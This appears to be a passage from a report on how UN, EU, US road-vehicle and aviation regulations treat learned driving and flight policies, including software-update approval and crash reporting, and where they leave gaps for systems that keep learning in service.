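The main rules for automated cars apply to the whole vehicle, whether its controller is learned or hand-written. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, with the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the criteria for acceptable risk to the conditions in which the system will operate. This difference matters for a learned policy, which may do well on average but badly in the conditions it meets in service. UN working groups have also drafted a regulation for automated driving in general.

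A separate UN rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, go back to them. A retrained driving policy would normally fall under this rule, but a policy that changed a little on every trip would be very hard to fit into it.

US federal rules put more weight on reporting after a crash. Under its Standing General Order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, including many too minor for a police report. The order doesn't require developers to get approval for a retrained policy. Waymo (2025) notes that an amended version took effect after June 16, 2025. Changes to reporting rules can alter the number of minor crashes on record even if the driving stays the same, so comparisons over time should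 focus on injuries and airbag deployments.

Aviation regulators have addressed learning more directly. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, because the second kind needs a different approach to assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models whose parameters are frozen at approval, and left reinforcement learning for a later edition. Both documents cover aviation in general and are not binding rules for drones. Neither includes a process for approving a drone policy that keeps learning in flight.
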